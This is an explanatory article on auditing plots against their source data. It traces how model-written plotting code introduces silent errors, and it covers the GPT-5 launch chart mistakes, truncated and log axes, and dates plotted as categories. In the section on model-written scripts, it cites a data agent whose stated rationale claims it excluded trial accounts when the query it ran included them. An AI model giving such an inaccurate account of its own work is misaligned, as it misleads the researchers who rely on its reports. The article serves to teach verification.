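# Auditing model-generated plots against their source data

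## From log file to figure: where errors enter

A short chain of programs produces a plot in a research paper. An experiment writes numbers to a file, a script processes them, and a plotting library draws the results as lines, bars and text. Auditing a plot means checking that it agrees with its source data (the stored results it should show) and tracing that data back to the raw log where one exists. The raw log is the file an experiment writes as it runs, before any filtering, averaging or smoothing.

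Large language models now write much of the plotting code between the log file and the figure. A researcher describes the chart and supplies a table of results, and the model returns a script for matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. *Demonstrating chart-plot* (Tang, Xie et al., 2026) reports that this takes seconds, and argues that the open problem is now fitting the chart to a paper's style and layout rather than writing the code. The evidence on whether such charts show the right numbers is less encouraging.

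### One log, five steps

The made-up log below is small enough to check by hand. An experimenter trains a model twice under each of two learning-rate settings, A and B, from two different random starting points, known as seeds. The program measures the validation loss (the model's error on data held back from training, so lower is better) four times in each run, and each time it writes a row with the setting, seed, step and loss. Here are the log's 16 rows side by side, with the means that the plotting script should compute.

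| Step | A, seed 1 | A, seed 2 | B, seed 1 | B, seed 2 | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1000 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The figure should contain two series (a series is one set of related plotted values, such as a curve or all the bars of one colour). B's curve should lie slightly below A's except at step 300, where B's second run became unstable and the mean jumps to 2.3.

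When the script loads the file, it may load the wrong one, such as a stale file that a later run or bug fix has superseded, or it may misread the right one. For example, if the training job crashed, restarted, and wrote its header line again in the middle of the log, the standard Python table reader treats the columns as text. A script that then converts the losses back to numbers but not the steps will still run to the end, and matplotlib will put the steps on a categorical axis, which spaces entries equally in order, whatever their numerical or calendar values. The gap from step 300 to step 1000 is then as wide as the gap from 200 to 300. If the script also sorts the steps as text, "1000" lands between "100" and "200". *Beyond Static Charts* (2026), which includes an error analysis of 250 model-made interactive charts, lists this confusion of numerical and categorical types among the causes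 of empty or incorrect views.

Next the script selects and aggregates rows. Restarted jobs often repeat rows, so a careful script removes duplicates. If it identifies them by setting and step alone, it keeps only the first row of each pair and discards seed 2. Eight rows remain, B now beats A at every step, and the jump at step 300 has gone. Similar faults turn up regularly in data-analysis agents, in which a language model plans an analysis, then writes and runs the code. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without matching the ranks and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. Another run lost a year of data when it joined two tables. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) also describes queries that group by the wrong key or leave out a required filter. Grouping the training log by step but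 not by setting would blend A and B into a single curve.

The next stage is transforming the data, through ratios, changes of unit, normalisation or smoothing. Many training plots use an exponential moving average, in which each point is a weighted average of the new value and the previous smoothed value. With equal weights, A's smoothed loss ends at 1.74 and B's at 1.79, so B finishes worse than A on the smoothed curve although its final mean loss is lower. This happens because the jump at step 300 still affects B's average. Models do poorly at this stage. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the experimental data behind charts in scientific papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.69 for the numbers they extracted and 0.24 for the numbers they then derived. The gap is wide, though the scoring matches values without checking what each one stands for,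 and *DEEPCHART* describes it as approximate.

The fourth step draws the marks and sets the scale. A script can plot one series with the other's values, or contain a wrong bar height that someone typed in by hand. If it draws the two final losses, 1.5 and 1.4, as bars on an axis that begins at 1.3, B's bar is half as tall as A's, although B's loss is only about 7% lower. A value axis that does not start at zero is called a truncated axis, and it enlarges differences between bars. On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal differences, so a fall from 4 to 3 takes up the same space as a fall from 2 to 1.5.

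The labels and caption come last. Matplotlib accepts the legend's names as a separate list and matches them to the curves in drawing order, so a reversed list swaps the labels on A's and B's curves. A caption can be wrong without any error in the code, for example by stating that B has the lower loss throughout training when it does not.

*VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,900 deliberately damaged charts with ten categories of flaw, including wrong axis labels, swapped legend labels, altered values and dropped series. Liu and colleagues inject all ten into the plotting code and leave the source table correct. The benchmark therefore covers drawing and labelling errors well but provides little information about loading or selection errors, which would also corrupt the table.

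### Data errors and display choices

These faults fall into two classes, which an auditor handles differently. In a data error, the figure omits or changes source values, or attaches them to the wrong name or position. The lost seed, the misplaced steps and the reversed legend are data errors. A display choice is a scale, range or smoothing setting that shows true values but can change what a reader concludes. Starting the bars at 1.3 is a display choice, because a reader can still get the true values, 1.5 and 1.4, from the axis.

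Whether something is a display choice or a data error can depend on a label. A curve marked as a moving average is a display choice, even if an unwise one. Labeling the same curve "mean validation loss" is a data error, because that name refers to unsmoothed values. Axis limits need similar care. Liu and colleagues use "axis truncation" to mean an axis limit that cuts off at least one value, which differs from the truncated axis defined above. If the axis for the training log stopped at 2.2, B's jump at step 300 would be cut off, and the figure would no longer match the source data.

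The quickest check for data errors is spot-reading, in which the auditor reads chosen points off the drawn figure and compares them with the stored values. B at step 300 should be at 2.3; if it is at 1.5, a seed is missing. Regeneration means deleting the figure and its intermediate files and rebuilding it from the raw logs. This exposes stale files and undocumented edits, but a faulty script will produce the same error again. Table comparison catches such errors by checking the figure against numbers computed separately from the same source data, for example with a few lines of new code that share nothing with the plotting script. None of these checks catches a truncated axis, so the auditor has to judge display choices separately, by asking what a hurried reader would conclude.

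### Why a script that runs is weak evidence

Python stops and prints an error message when it cannot carry out an instruction, but not when it draws the wrong bar. *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026) reports that, for one chart-writing model, mismatched dimensions caused 72.3% of the Python scripts' execution failures, for example when the lists of horizontal and vertical positions had unequal lengths. A script that plots three losses against four steps crashes, but if it has all four losses in the wrong order, it still produces a finished plot.

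Plotting benchmarks have relied on the failures that Python reports, because a computer can count them. *VisCoder* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures the execution pass rate, the share of scripts that run without error, and sorts failures by Python exception type, such as KeyError and ValueError. It also lets models use the error message to repair a failed script. With up to three repairs, GPT-4o raised its pass rate on the Plotly library from 77.7% to 97.7%, but only 61% of the resulting charts scored 75 or more out of 100 for similarity to the reference plot. A script can therefore run without error and still produce a chart that falls well short of the reference, though the scores do not measure wrong data, since some of the shortfall is style and another copy of GPT-4o did the scoring.

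*IChart2Code* (2026) counts data faults directly in 1,508 interactive charts from four models. Of these charts, 19.1% failed to run. Of the 1,220 that did run, 25.8% failed at least one test of data fidelity, most often because data was missing or extra. About 315 charts therefore had a data fault, compared with 288 that crashed. Yan and colleagues call such results silent errors, meaning outputs that are plausible but wrong and show no sign of failure. They audited 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent, had scored zero on one of three benchmarks, and found that 405 had returned normal-looking but incorrect results. Across the same benchmarks, the agent failed to deliver anything only 84 times. The most common silent error was wrong scope or selection, which corresponds to the second step of the path.

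The mix of errors also seems to shift as models improve. In *RealChart2Code* (2026), open-weight models are especially prone to writing code that does not run. Proprietary models mostly make data-mapping errors, where the chart's structure looks right but a series is on the wrong axis. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these studies, so the exact rates will have changed. But even if their code crashes less often, that is no reason to expect fewer silent errors.

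### Faults inside the plotting library

A correct script can still produce a wrong plot, because plotting libraries have bugs. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covers 564 bugs that were reported between September 2021 and September 2023 and that developers confirmed and fixed. They came from matplotlib (258 bugs), Plots.jl for Julia (125), Chart.js for JavaScript (112), ggplot2 for R (50) and plotters for Rust (19). The most common symptom was an incorrect or inaccurate plot (225 bugs, 39.9%), followed by crashes (199 bugs, 35.3%).

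| Kind of wrong plot | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Missing element, such as a legend or part of the chart | 52 |
| Misplaced element | 49 |
| Incorrect shape | 31 |
| Incorrect colour | 28 |
| Unintended element | 19 |
| Improper scaling | 18 |
| Inaccurate text | 17 |
| Incorrect curve path | 11 |

A bug in ggplot2 made a correct script colour the cells of a heatmap using the wrong values. The heatmap showed 53,940 diamonds by price and weight, and many cells that should have been deep blue were light blue. A dealer could have misjudged which diamonds were most common. After the fix, only five light-blue cells remained.

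The study counts reported bugs, so it doesn't measure how often plots come out wrong. Many of the bugs, such as a title that overlaps a number, don't misrepresent the data. Colour, scaling and curve path bugs, the kinds most likely to make a plot show a wrong value, account for 57 of the 225. Users notice a crash at once but may never notice a miscoloured cell, so bug reports probably undercount the less visible errors. Regenerating a figure with the same library version will reproduce the bug, but an auditor can catch it by spot-reading the figure or redrawing it in a second library.

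### Plots that no code drew

All of this assumes that code placed the marks. An image generator produces pixels from a description, so the bars it draws aren't plotted from a table of values. *PaperBanana* (2026), a system for illustrating academic papers, describes standard image models as unsuitable for statistical plots, which need numerical precision, and uses executable code for them. In *Camyla* (2026), an automated research system for medical imaging, an agent also writes matplotlib scripts for the result plots, while an image model draws the network architecture diagram. Camyla regenerates any image under 12 kilobytes because it is likely to be a placeholder, but this check would not catch an image with wrong content.

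In a code-drawn plot, the same few lines of code usually place every point in a series, so a handful of correct readings is decent evidence that the rest are correct. In a painted plot, no rule connects one bar's height to the next, so five correct bars are no evidence that the sixth is correct. There is also no script to rerun. An auditor who finds a painted results plot should discard it and plot the source data with code.

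### When a model writes the script

People who write their own plotting scripts usually open the log first, and would probably stop at a loss of 3.1 among values near 1.6. A researcher who asks a model for the figure may see only the figure, which doesn't show the lost seed. In *Fiction vs Friction*, Spivak and Tory (2025) write that a model can produce a plausible but wrong chart instantly, while verifying it takes time and effort, and people often take charts at face value. They expect this tension may decide whether users check at all.

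*RealChart2Code* found that models often make the change a user asks for but introduce errors in parts of the code that had been correct. A figure that passed its checks therefore needs to be checked again after even a small edit, such as enlarging the legend. Reading the model's own account of its analysis is also no substitute for checking the code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* warns that a rationale may state that the analysis excluded trial accounts when the query that ran included them.

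It helps to keep a provenance record with each figure, listing the input files, code version, filters and row counts behind it. The script should compute the counts as it runs, so that they reflect what the code did, not what it was meant to do. For the training log, a line reading "16 rows read, 8 dropped as duplicates" would be enough to alert the researcher to a problem with the duplicate filter, since the log has no repeated rows.

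## Wrong heights, truncated axes and log scales: the GPT-5 launch charts

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-5 in a livestream full of benchmark charts. One chart covered SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can write a patch that fixes a described problem in a code repository. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes GPT-5's bar as a stack. The lower part was its score without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering), 52.8%, and thinking added 22.1 points for a total of 74.9%. The chart also showed two older OpenAI models, o3 at 69.1% and GPT-4o at 30.8%.

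The bar heights did not match these numbers. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were equally tall, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. Landymore, in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, wrote that the 52.8% bar was nearly twice as tall as the 69.1% bar. The table below sets the height of o3's bar to 100.

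| Bar | Score | Correct height | Height in the livestream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 45 | 100 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | 76 | nearly 200 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9% | 108 | taller still |

GPT-5's bar should have been about 8% taller than o3's. The PC Gamer article *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* says that, at a glance, the chart gives an impression of total dominance.

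About 25 minutes later, OpenAI showed a chart of "coding deception", the rate at which a model behaved deceptively in coding tests, where lower is better. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0 and o3's 47.4, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. PC Gamer estimated that o3's bar was roughly three times as tall.

### What OpenAI corrected

Kellogg noted on the day of the launch that OpenAI had already fixed the coding chart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives the same scores as the original chart, 74.9% and 69.1%. In the deception chart, OpenAI changed the rate for GPT-5 to 16.5%, according to PC Gamer. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bar in the livestream was about the right height, but its label was wrong.

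Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same account on Reddit. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him as writing that the coding numbers were accurate but the bars were not, and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers". The same article said the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, but the label had made it look worse, giving a deception rate three times the corrected one. When a bar and its label disagree, a reader can't tell from the chart alone which is right and can easily guess wrong.

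No source establishes that a model drew these charts. FlowingData observed that OpenAI did not say whether it had used ChatGPT, and Landymore wrote that the company had not confirmed using GPT-5. Altman blamed human error. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that "people were working late and were very tired", and reports that he said the accompanying blog post and system card (OpenAI's document on the model's testing) were accurate. Tech.co remarked that outsiders have only Altman's word for this. PC Gamer's headline suggests that GPT-5 probably made the charts, but the only evidence it offers is the mistakes, and people make such mistakes too. A designer could have produced o3's bar by copying GPT-4o's, moving it and editing only the text, and a script with one wrong height typed into it could have produced the same bar.

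The redrawn coding chart still needs a footnote. OpenAI's scores omit 23 of the 500 problems, because the solutions to these did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. Some observers suspected that OpenAI omitted them to put GPT-5 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the remaining 477 problems. Over all 500, its score would lie between about 71%, if it failed every omitted problem, and 76%, if it solved them all. The omission hardly affects the comparison with o3, because OpenAI generally left these problems out of its own scores. But it makes GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 unreliable, even when the bars are drawn correctly.

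### The order test

Many misleading charts have an unusual axis, so an auditor should check whether one explains the coding chart before calling its bars wrong.

On a linear axis that starts at s, a value v gets a bar of height k(v − s), where k sets the scale. On a log axis, the height is k(log v − log s). Both heights increase with v for any s and any positive k, so a larger value always gets a taller bar. Either axis would therefore make the 69.1 bar tallest and the 30.8 bar shortest. In the livestream chart, the 52.8 bar was tallest and the other two were level, so neither a truncated axis nor a log scale can explain it.

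Neither an upper limit on the axis nor an upside-down axis explains the chart. An upper limit of 30 would cut the bars for 69.1 and 30.8 to the same height, but it would do the same to the bar for 52.8, which lies between them. An upside-down axis reverses the order of the bars but still gives different values different heights. Separate scales for separate bars could produce any picture, but every bar in this chart showed accuracy on the same benchmark. The fault must therefore lie in the numbers or in the drawing.

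The order test needs no tick marks and takes a few seconds: rank the stored values, rank the bars by height, and compare the two rankings. It exposes both launch charts at once. (It works on horizontal positions too, although an axis can keep entries in order and still space them wrongly.)

Checking only the order of the bars misses every fault that preserves the ranking. If o3's bar had been drawn at the height for 55%, it would still have fallen between the heights for GPT-5's two scores, and the chart would have passed. Comparing the gaps catches this, because differences in height are proportional to differences in value on any linear axis, truncated or not. o3's score is 16.3 points above GPT-5's score without thinking and 5.8 points below GPT-5's full score, so the lower gap should be almost three times the upper one.

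To find which part of a chart is wrong, an auditor can look for the smallest change that makes the whole chart consistent. In the deception chart, that change is correcting the label 50.0. PC Gamer noticed that another pair of bars on the same slide, 9% for GPT-5 and 86.7% for o3, had the right proportions, which is good evidence that the slide's axis started at zero. If o3's bar is three times as tall as GPT-5's and stands for 47.4, GPT-5's stands for about 16. Spot-reading would therefore have come within a point of the true figure before OpenAI published it.

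In the coding chart, o3's bar is probably the wrong one. A bar for 52.8 should be 1.7 times as tall as a bar for 30.8, which fits Landymore's "nearly twice". If so, GPT-5's and GPT-4o's bars were correct, and o3's was drawn at GPT-4o's height. This inference rests on one journalist's estimate by eye, and Altman did not go into such detail.

Both faults were visible only because the bar heights did not match their labels. Matplotlib's bar_label function prevents such mismatches by writing each bar's own height above it. This is an improvement, but it makes some errors harder to detect. If the script reads the wrong score, the bar and label will both show it, and the order test will find nothing. The auditor then has to compare the chart with the source data. For the coding chart, this was possible on launch day, using a table in OpenAI's own post for developers.

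### Truncated axes

An axis can keep bars in the right order and still misrepresent their relative sizes. Suppose two models have accuracies a = 93% and b = 90%, and the axis starts at s. Each bar's height is its value minus s, so the ratio of the heights is (a − s)/(b − s). With s = 88%, the better model's bar is 2.5 times as tall, although its accuracy is only 1.03 times as high.

Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, proposed a "lie factor" for such cases, which is the relative difference in the drawing divided by the relative difference in the data. The drawn difference is (a − b)/(b − s) and the difference in the data is (a − b)/b, so the lie factor is b/(b − s). It doesn't depend on the larger value, and it grows as the start of the axis gets closer to the smaller one.

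| Axis starts at | Ratio of heights, 93% to 90% | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.03 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 9 |
| 88% | 2.5 | 45 |
| 89% | 4 | 90 |

The exaggeration is mild over most of the range and then grows very quickly. Starting the axis at 50% distorts this comparison only a little, but moving the start from 88% to 89% doubles the exaggeration.

An auditor can also use the formula to find an axis start that the chart does not show, by measuring the bars. If R is the ratio of the drawn heights, the axis starts at s = (Rb − a)/(R − 1). *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a chart aired on Fox News in which one tax rate's bar is six times as tall as another's. The rates differ by 4.6 points and their ratio is 1.13, so they are about 35% and 39.6%. The axis must have started near 34%.

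The same calculation also checks the deception chart. The bar labeled 47.4 is about three times as tall as the bar labeled 50.0. If both labels were correct, the axis would have to start at 51.3, which is impossible because it is above both values. Replacing 50.0 with 16.5 puts the start at about 1, which is close enough to zero given that "three times" is a rough estimate.

In principle, truncating the axis distorts bar charts most because readers judge a bar by its length. *Graphical integrity issues in open access publications* calls the rule against this the principle of proportional ink and traces it to Tufte, who wanted the physical size of a mark to be proportional to the number it represents. A bar that starts at 88% breaks the rule even when every tick label is correct.

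A chart can mislead without anyone intending it. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* warns that software that rescales values automatically can produce a misleading bar plot even when the titles, labels and ticks are correct. Matplotlib starts bars at zero by default but fits the axis of a line chart to the data. A truncated bar chart in matplotlib therefore usually means that a person or a model set the limits explicitly, and searching the script for `set_ylim` will find the line. Truncation is only a display choice, but the person who signs the paper ought to know about it.

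### Log scales

Equal distances on a log scale represent equal ratios, so the point halfway between 1 and 10 is about 3.16, the square root of 10. A reader who mistakes the scale for linear would read that point as 5.5, which is 74% too high.

A log scale can flatten or enlarge a difference, depending on where the values lie. If daily cases go from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000, a log scale shows two equal steps, although the second adds ten times as many cases. But it enlarges the gap between training losses of 0.02 and 0.01. On a linear axis from 0 to 2, that gap takes up half a percent of the height, too little to notice. On a log scale, it is as tall as the gap between 2 and 1.

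A log scale cannot show zero. Depending on its settings, matplotlib either leaves zeros out or clips them to a tiny positive number, which sends the curve off the bottom of the plot. If a script plots a model's failures at three checkpoints as 12, 3 and 0, the best result is missing and the curve appears to end early. An auditor can catch this by comparing the number of visible points with the number of rows in the source data. Some scripts add a small constant to every value so that zeros appear. The height of those points then depends on the constant, and a careless choice can exaggerate or understate the improvement.

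Bars do not work on log scales because their heights depend on where the axis begins. A bar for 100 is twice as tall as a bar for 10 if the axis starts at 1, but only 1.5 times as tall if it starts at 0.1. A log scale has no zero, so any starting point is arbitrary. Points are a better mark for such data.

Careful figures have the scale in the axis label. In others, the ticks usually show it. The scale is logarithmic if the labels 1, 10 and 100 are equally far apart, or if small unlabelled ticks crowd together as they approach each labelled one. Between 1 and 10 on a log scale, the tick for 2 is 30% of the way up, the tick for 5 is at 70%, and the tick for 9 is at 95%.

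Model-written scripts sometimes strip the ticks for a cleaner look. The auditor can still tell a linear axis from a log one by using two points on the curve whose stored values are far apart, such as 50 and 2. They find where the curve crosses the height exactly halfway between the two points on the page, then look up the stored value there. A value near 26, the average of 50 and 2, means a linear axis, and a value near 10, the square root of 50 times 2, means a log axis. The test doesn't work on a narrow range. For losses of 2.5 and 1.5, the halfway value would be 2.0 on a linear axis and 1.94 on a log axis, which is too close to distinguish by eye. But the two scales look nearly alike over such a range, so the choice between them matters much less.

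### What the axis does to readers

Correll and colleagues ran three online experiments on truncation. In the first, 40 people each rated 48 simple charts of two or three values, half of them bar charts and half line charts. The vertical axis started at 0, 25% or 50%, and the values rose or fell by 12.5% or 25%. Participants rated how different the values were, or how fast they were changing, on a five-point scale. The higher the axis started, the larger the change seemed. Ratings averaged 0.36 points higher when the axis started at 25% than when it started at zero. Bar and line charts showed no significant difference, which does not fit the common view that truncation is a problem of bar charts.

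Most participants knew about truncated axes, and 78% correctly answered a question involving one in a chart-reading test. So Correll and colleagues tested whether a visual warning would help. They showed 32 new people bar charts with either a visible break in the axis and bars or bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design reliably lowered the ratings, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05) and the group was small, so a modest benefit remains possible.

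A third experiment, with 25 people, tested whether readers were ignoring the axis labels. Participants had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. Their estimates of the change between the bars were no worse on truncated charts, but their ratings still rose with truncation, so readers can know the right numbers and still feel that the difference is big. Estimates of individual values were worse only when the axis began at 25%, perhaps because the midpoint of that axis is 62.5%, which is awkward to work from.

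Unlike these charts, the ones Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) tested in *Misleading graphs in context* had a subject, and their conclusion is more relaxed. They invented a bird, the Bluebeak, whose numbers in Denmark were growing, and told some American adults that it was endangered and others that it was an invasive pest. Each person saw one line chart, with an axis that started either at zero or two standard deviations below the mean. Among the 247 people analysed, opinions of the growth differed by 1.86 points between the two stories, on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Driessen and colleagues report no significant effect of the axis once they allow for graph literacy, meaning skill at reading charts, and in their title they describe misleading graphs as "less misleading than expected".

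Their own numbers suggest that truncating the axis did inflate people's estimates. The true increase was about 16%. People who saw the axis start at zero estimated 17% to 22% on average, and those who saw the truncated axis estimated 28% to 29%. In the model without graph literacy, truncation raised the estimate by 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 12.4. Adding literacy made the effect non-significant, but that model also let the effect of the axis vary with literacy. Its axis coefficient of 5.7 points therefore describes a person who scored zero on the literacy test, and hardly anyone did. At the average score of about 1.7 out of 4, the same model still predicts a difference of about 9 points, so the effect became non-significant because the model estimated it less precisely. The effect on opinions, about a quarter of a point, was small compared with that of the story.

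The two studies suggest that truncation changes how big a difference looks, and that its effect on what people conclude depends on what else they know. Readers of a machine learning paper often know little beyond the bars and the caption, which both come from the same author.

In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 130 Dutch vocational students and recent graduates, who rated the difference between two values in charts with truncated bars, wrongly scaled icons or tilted pies, then in corrected versions, and then in a fresh set. The corrections reduced the misleading effect, and participants were afterwards less misled by new charts of the same type. Keeping the original's colourful design in the correction made no difference. An earlier experiment by the group found that placing the correct chart next to the misleading one worked best.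 Auditors can easily do this by redrawing a suspicious bar chart from zero and comparing the two side by side.

The evidence on log scales comes mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when such charts reached a general audience. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations (2021)* notes that a log scale may display a trend better, but cites a study in which people who saw deaths on a log scale understood the pandemic's trajectory less accurately. *On the role of data, statistics and decisions in a pandemic (2021)* cites work by Romano and colleagues in urging caution, because log scales can lead superficial readers to underestimate growth and require more statistical skill from everyone else. These findings concern the general public and counts of deaths, where the absolute number matters. A log scale is the right tool for a researcher checking whether a loss is still halving every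 thousand steps, since that depends on ratios, provided that the axis is labeled as logarithmic.

### When truncation is the right choice

Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* held that every chart of positive values should start at zero. Few writers on charts now agree, and Correll and colleagues collect the objections. Alberto Cairo, who wrote *How Charts Lie*, asks for a zero baseline when a chart shows values by height or length, but argues that lines show values by position and angle, which a higher baseline doesn't distort. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West hold that the principle of proportional ink does not apply to lines, since they don't use shaded area to represent quantity. Tufte advised choosing a baseline for time series that shows the data, even if it leaves out zero.

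The experiments weaken the part of this case that says lines are immune because readers judge them by position, since truncated lines inflated the ratings no less than truncated bars did. The stronger argument is that a zero baseline can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart tweeted by the magazine *National Review* whose temperature axis starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes global warming look like a nearly flat line. Zero Fahrenheit is arbitrary, and a change of a degree or two matters a great deal. Chad Skelton's rule is that most line charts should start at zero, except when zero is arbitrary or when a small but important change would be hard to see. For example, a 2% move in a stock price can mean enormous gains or losses.

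Correll and colleagues argue that no axis is neutral, because every axis makes differences look larger or smaller and the data don't determine how large a difference should look. They therefore don't sort charts into honest and dishonest ones. They say the designer has to decide what size of difference matters and choose the axis range to suit. They also cite a study by Witt in which readers classified effect sizes most accurately when the axis spanned 1.5 standard deviations of the data, a range that would often leave out zero.

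The natural yardstick for a gap between benchmark results is the variation between repeated runs. Suppose the 93% and 90% from earlier are each the average of five training runs. If single runs differ from their average by about 0.3 points, a gap of 3 points is real, and an axis from 88% lets the reader see it. If they differ by 4 points, the same axis makes noise look like a 2.5-fold lead. Drawing each run as a dot beside its average shows the reader which case applies. Dots, unlike bars, don't need an axis that starts at zero, so the author can zoom in without making one model look two and a half times as good as another. A model asked to review the chart may not raise the issue. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) found that 16 models had a basic ability to spot misleading charts, but that it depended on the wording of the prompt.

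## Dates plotted as categories: Claude's chart of Kevin Warsh's statements

In early 2026, soon after President Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to chair the Federal Reserve, the economist Paul Krugman published a chart with its dates in the right order but wrongly spaced. (The financial data site MacroMicro dates the nomination to 30 January.) The chart illustrated his argument, in *Kevin Warsh and Weathervane Economics*, that Warsh wants tight money when Democrats are in power and loose money under a Republican president. It came from Neil Dutta of the research firm Renaissance Macro, who had asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rate Warsh's speeches and public comments as hawkish (favouring high interest rates to hold down inflation) or dovish (favouring low ones). The ratings were very hawkish in the years after the 2008 financial crisis and turned dovish after Trump won the 2024 election.

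*Plotting via Claude*, a post on the blog leancrew, criticizes the chart's horizontal axis for spacing the points evenly although the dates were not, apparently because Claude had treated entries like "2006-10" as categories. The post assumes that Claude drew the chart as well as rating the statements. That is likely, but Krugman mentions only the ratings.

The even spacing hid a gap of several years, which began after Trump passed Warsh over for the same job in his first term. Krugman told his readers that they would see the gap if they looked carefully, and repeated Dutta's explanation that Warsh had said too little in public about monetary policy in those years for Claude to rate. The blogger redrew the chart with the points at their real dates and the year labels at 1 January, so that readers could see the gap without looking carefully.

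The chart spaced its 29 points equally, so the silence took up one of 28 intervals, less than 4% of the axis. The last seven points, all dovish, took up six intervals, or 21%. If they all date from after the November 2024 election, as Krugman's account implies, they belong in about the last 7% of a time-scaled axis starting in 2006.

Correcting the dates doesn't overturn Krugman's argument, since the ratings keep their order. But it shows a gap in his evidence that covers part of Trump's first term. That term was the only time between 2009 and 2025 when a Republican was president, so it is a natural test of whether Warsh's views follow the party in power.

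### How a date becomes a position

Neither post names the software that drew the chart, but the blogger's explanation fits how matplotlib handles text. Such an error happens in two steps, first when the script reads the dates from the file and then when it draws the points.

*How pandas infers data types when parsing CSV files* explains that pandas, the standard Python table reader, first tries to read a column as integers, then tries other types in turn, and falls back on text if they fail. The entry "2006-10" is not a number, so pandas leaves the column as text unless the script tells it to parse dates.

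When the script then draws the points, matplotlib picks a converter based on the data type. Matplotlib's *Plotting dates and strings* describes the two built-in converters. The date converter turns each date into the number of days since 1 January 1970, so October 2006 is plotted at 13,422. The text converter puts the first distinct entry at position 0, the next new entry at 1, and so on, with a labeled tick at each. If "2006-10" comes first in the file, it is plotted at 0, and the next date is plotted at 1 whether it is a month or a decade later.

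Matplotlib places text entries along the axis in the order they first appear. In an example from its guide *Fixing too many ticks*, a September date listed after October, November and December ends up at the right-hand end of the axis. The guide warns that numbers and dates can become text "without notice" when a script reads them from a file. At least one older version of Matplotlib logs a message suggesting a conversion if all the strings could be numbers or dates, but it does so at the "info" level, which Python hides by default. Calling `plt.set_loglevel("info")` before drawing the figure makes the message visible.

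In Recharts, a charting library for web pages, the horizontal axis is categorical by default, according to the guide *What is Axis domain and scale*. Converting the dates to numbers is therefore not enough, and the script must also declare a numeric axis. Plotly works out the axis type from the data and has a separate type for dates, according to the course notes *Plotting Categorical Data*. The same file can therefore produce an evenly spaced axis in one library and a true time axis in another, so redrawing the figure in a second library can also expose this fault.

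### Four checkpoints

A repeated header line, as in the earlier example, or a single comma can cause the same fault in a training log. Suppose a researcher tests a model at steps 100, 200, 400 and 5,000, and someone types the last step into the results file as "5,000" instead of "5000". By default, pandas does not recognise thousands separators, so it reads the whole column as text. The table shows where each checkpoint lands on the axis.

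| Step | Accuracy | Position if steps are numbers | Position if steps are text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 400 | 58% | 6% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 100% | 100% |

When steps are plotted as numbers, the curve rises steeply at the left edge and then runs almost flat. Accuracy rises by 10 points per 100 steps at first, then by 4, then by 0.17. When steps are plotted as text, each segment's slope is just the gain between neighbouring checkpoints, which is 10 points, then 8, then 8. The last two segments look equally steep, although progress was 23 times slower in the last one, which covers 4,600 steps instead of 200. A reader of the text version would expect further training to keep producing large gains, but at the last measured rate, another 200 steps would add about a third of a point.

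The figure looks correct because the steps are in order and every label sits under the right point. An auditor who finds the label "400" and reads off 58% will also see no error. The axis could be mistaken for a log scale, which would also space 100, 200 and 400 evenly because each is double the last. But 5,000 is about 3.6 doublings above 400, so on a log scale the last interval would be about 3.6 times as wide as the others.

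The auditor therefore has to check the spacing as well as the labels, by comparing the distances between ticks with the differences between their values. Someone who has the script can also check which converter the axis uses, a debugging step Matplotlib recommends. An axis of ordinary numbers has no converter, while a text axis uses `StrCategoryConverter`. Another test is to draw a vertical line at the number 400. On a numeric axis it passes through the third checkpoint, but on a text axis it lands at position 400, far to the right of the whole curve.

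Plotting a second run can make the fault visible. If the second run has a checkpoint at step 300 and the first doesn't, the text "300" is a new category, so matplotlib places it after "5,000". The second curve then runs off to the right and doubles back. If both runs use the same checkpoints, the figure looks normal.

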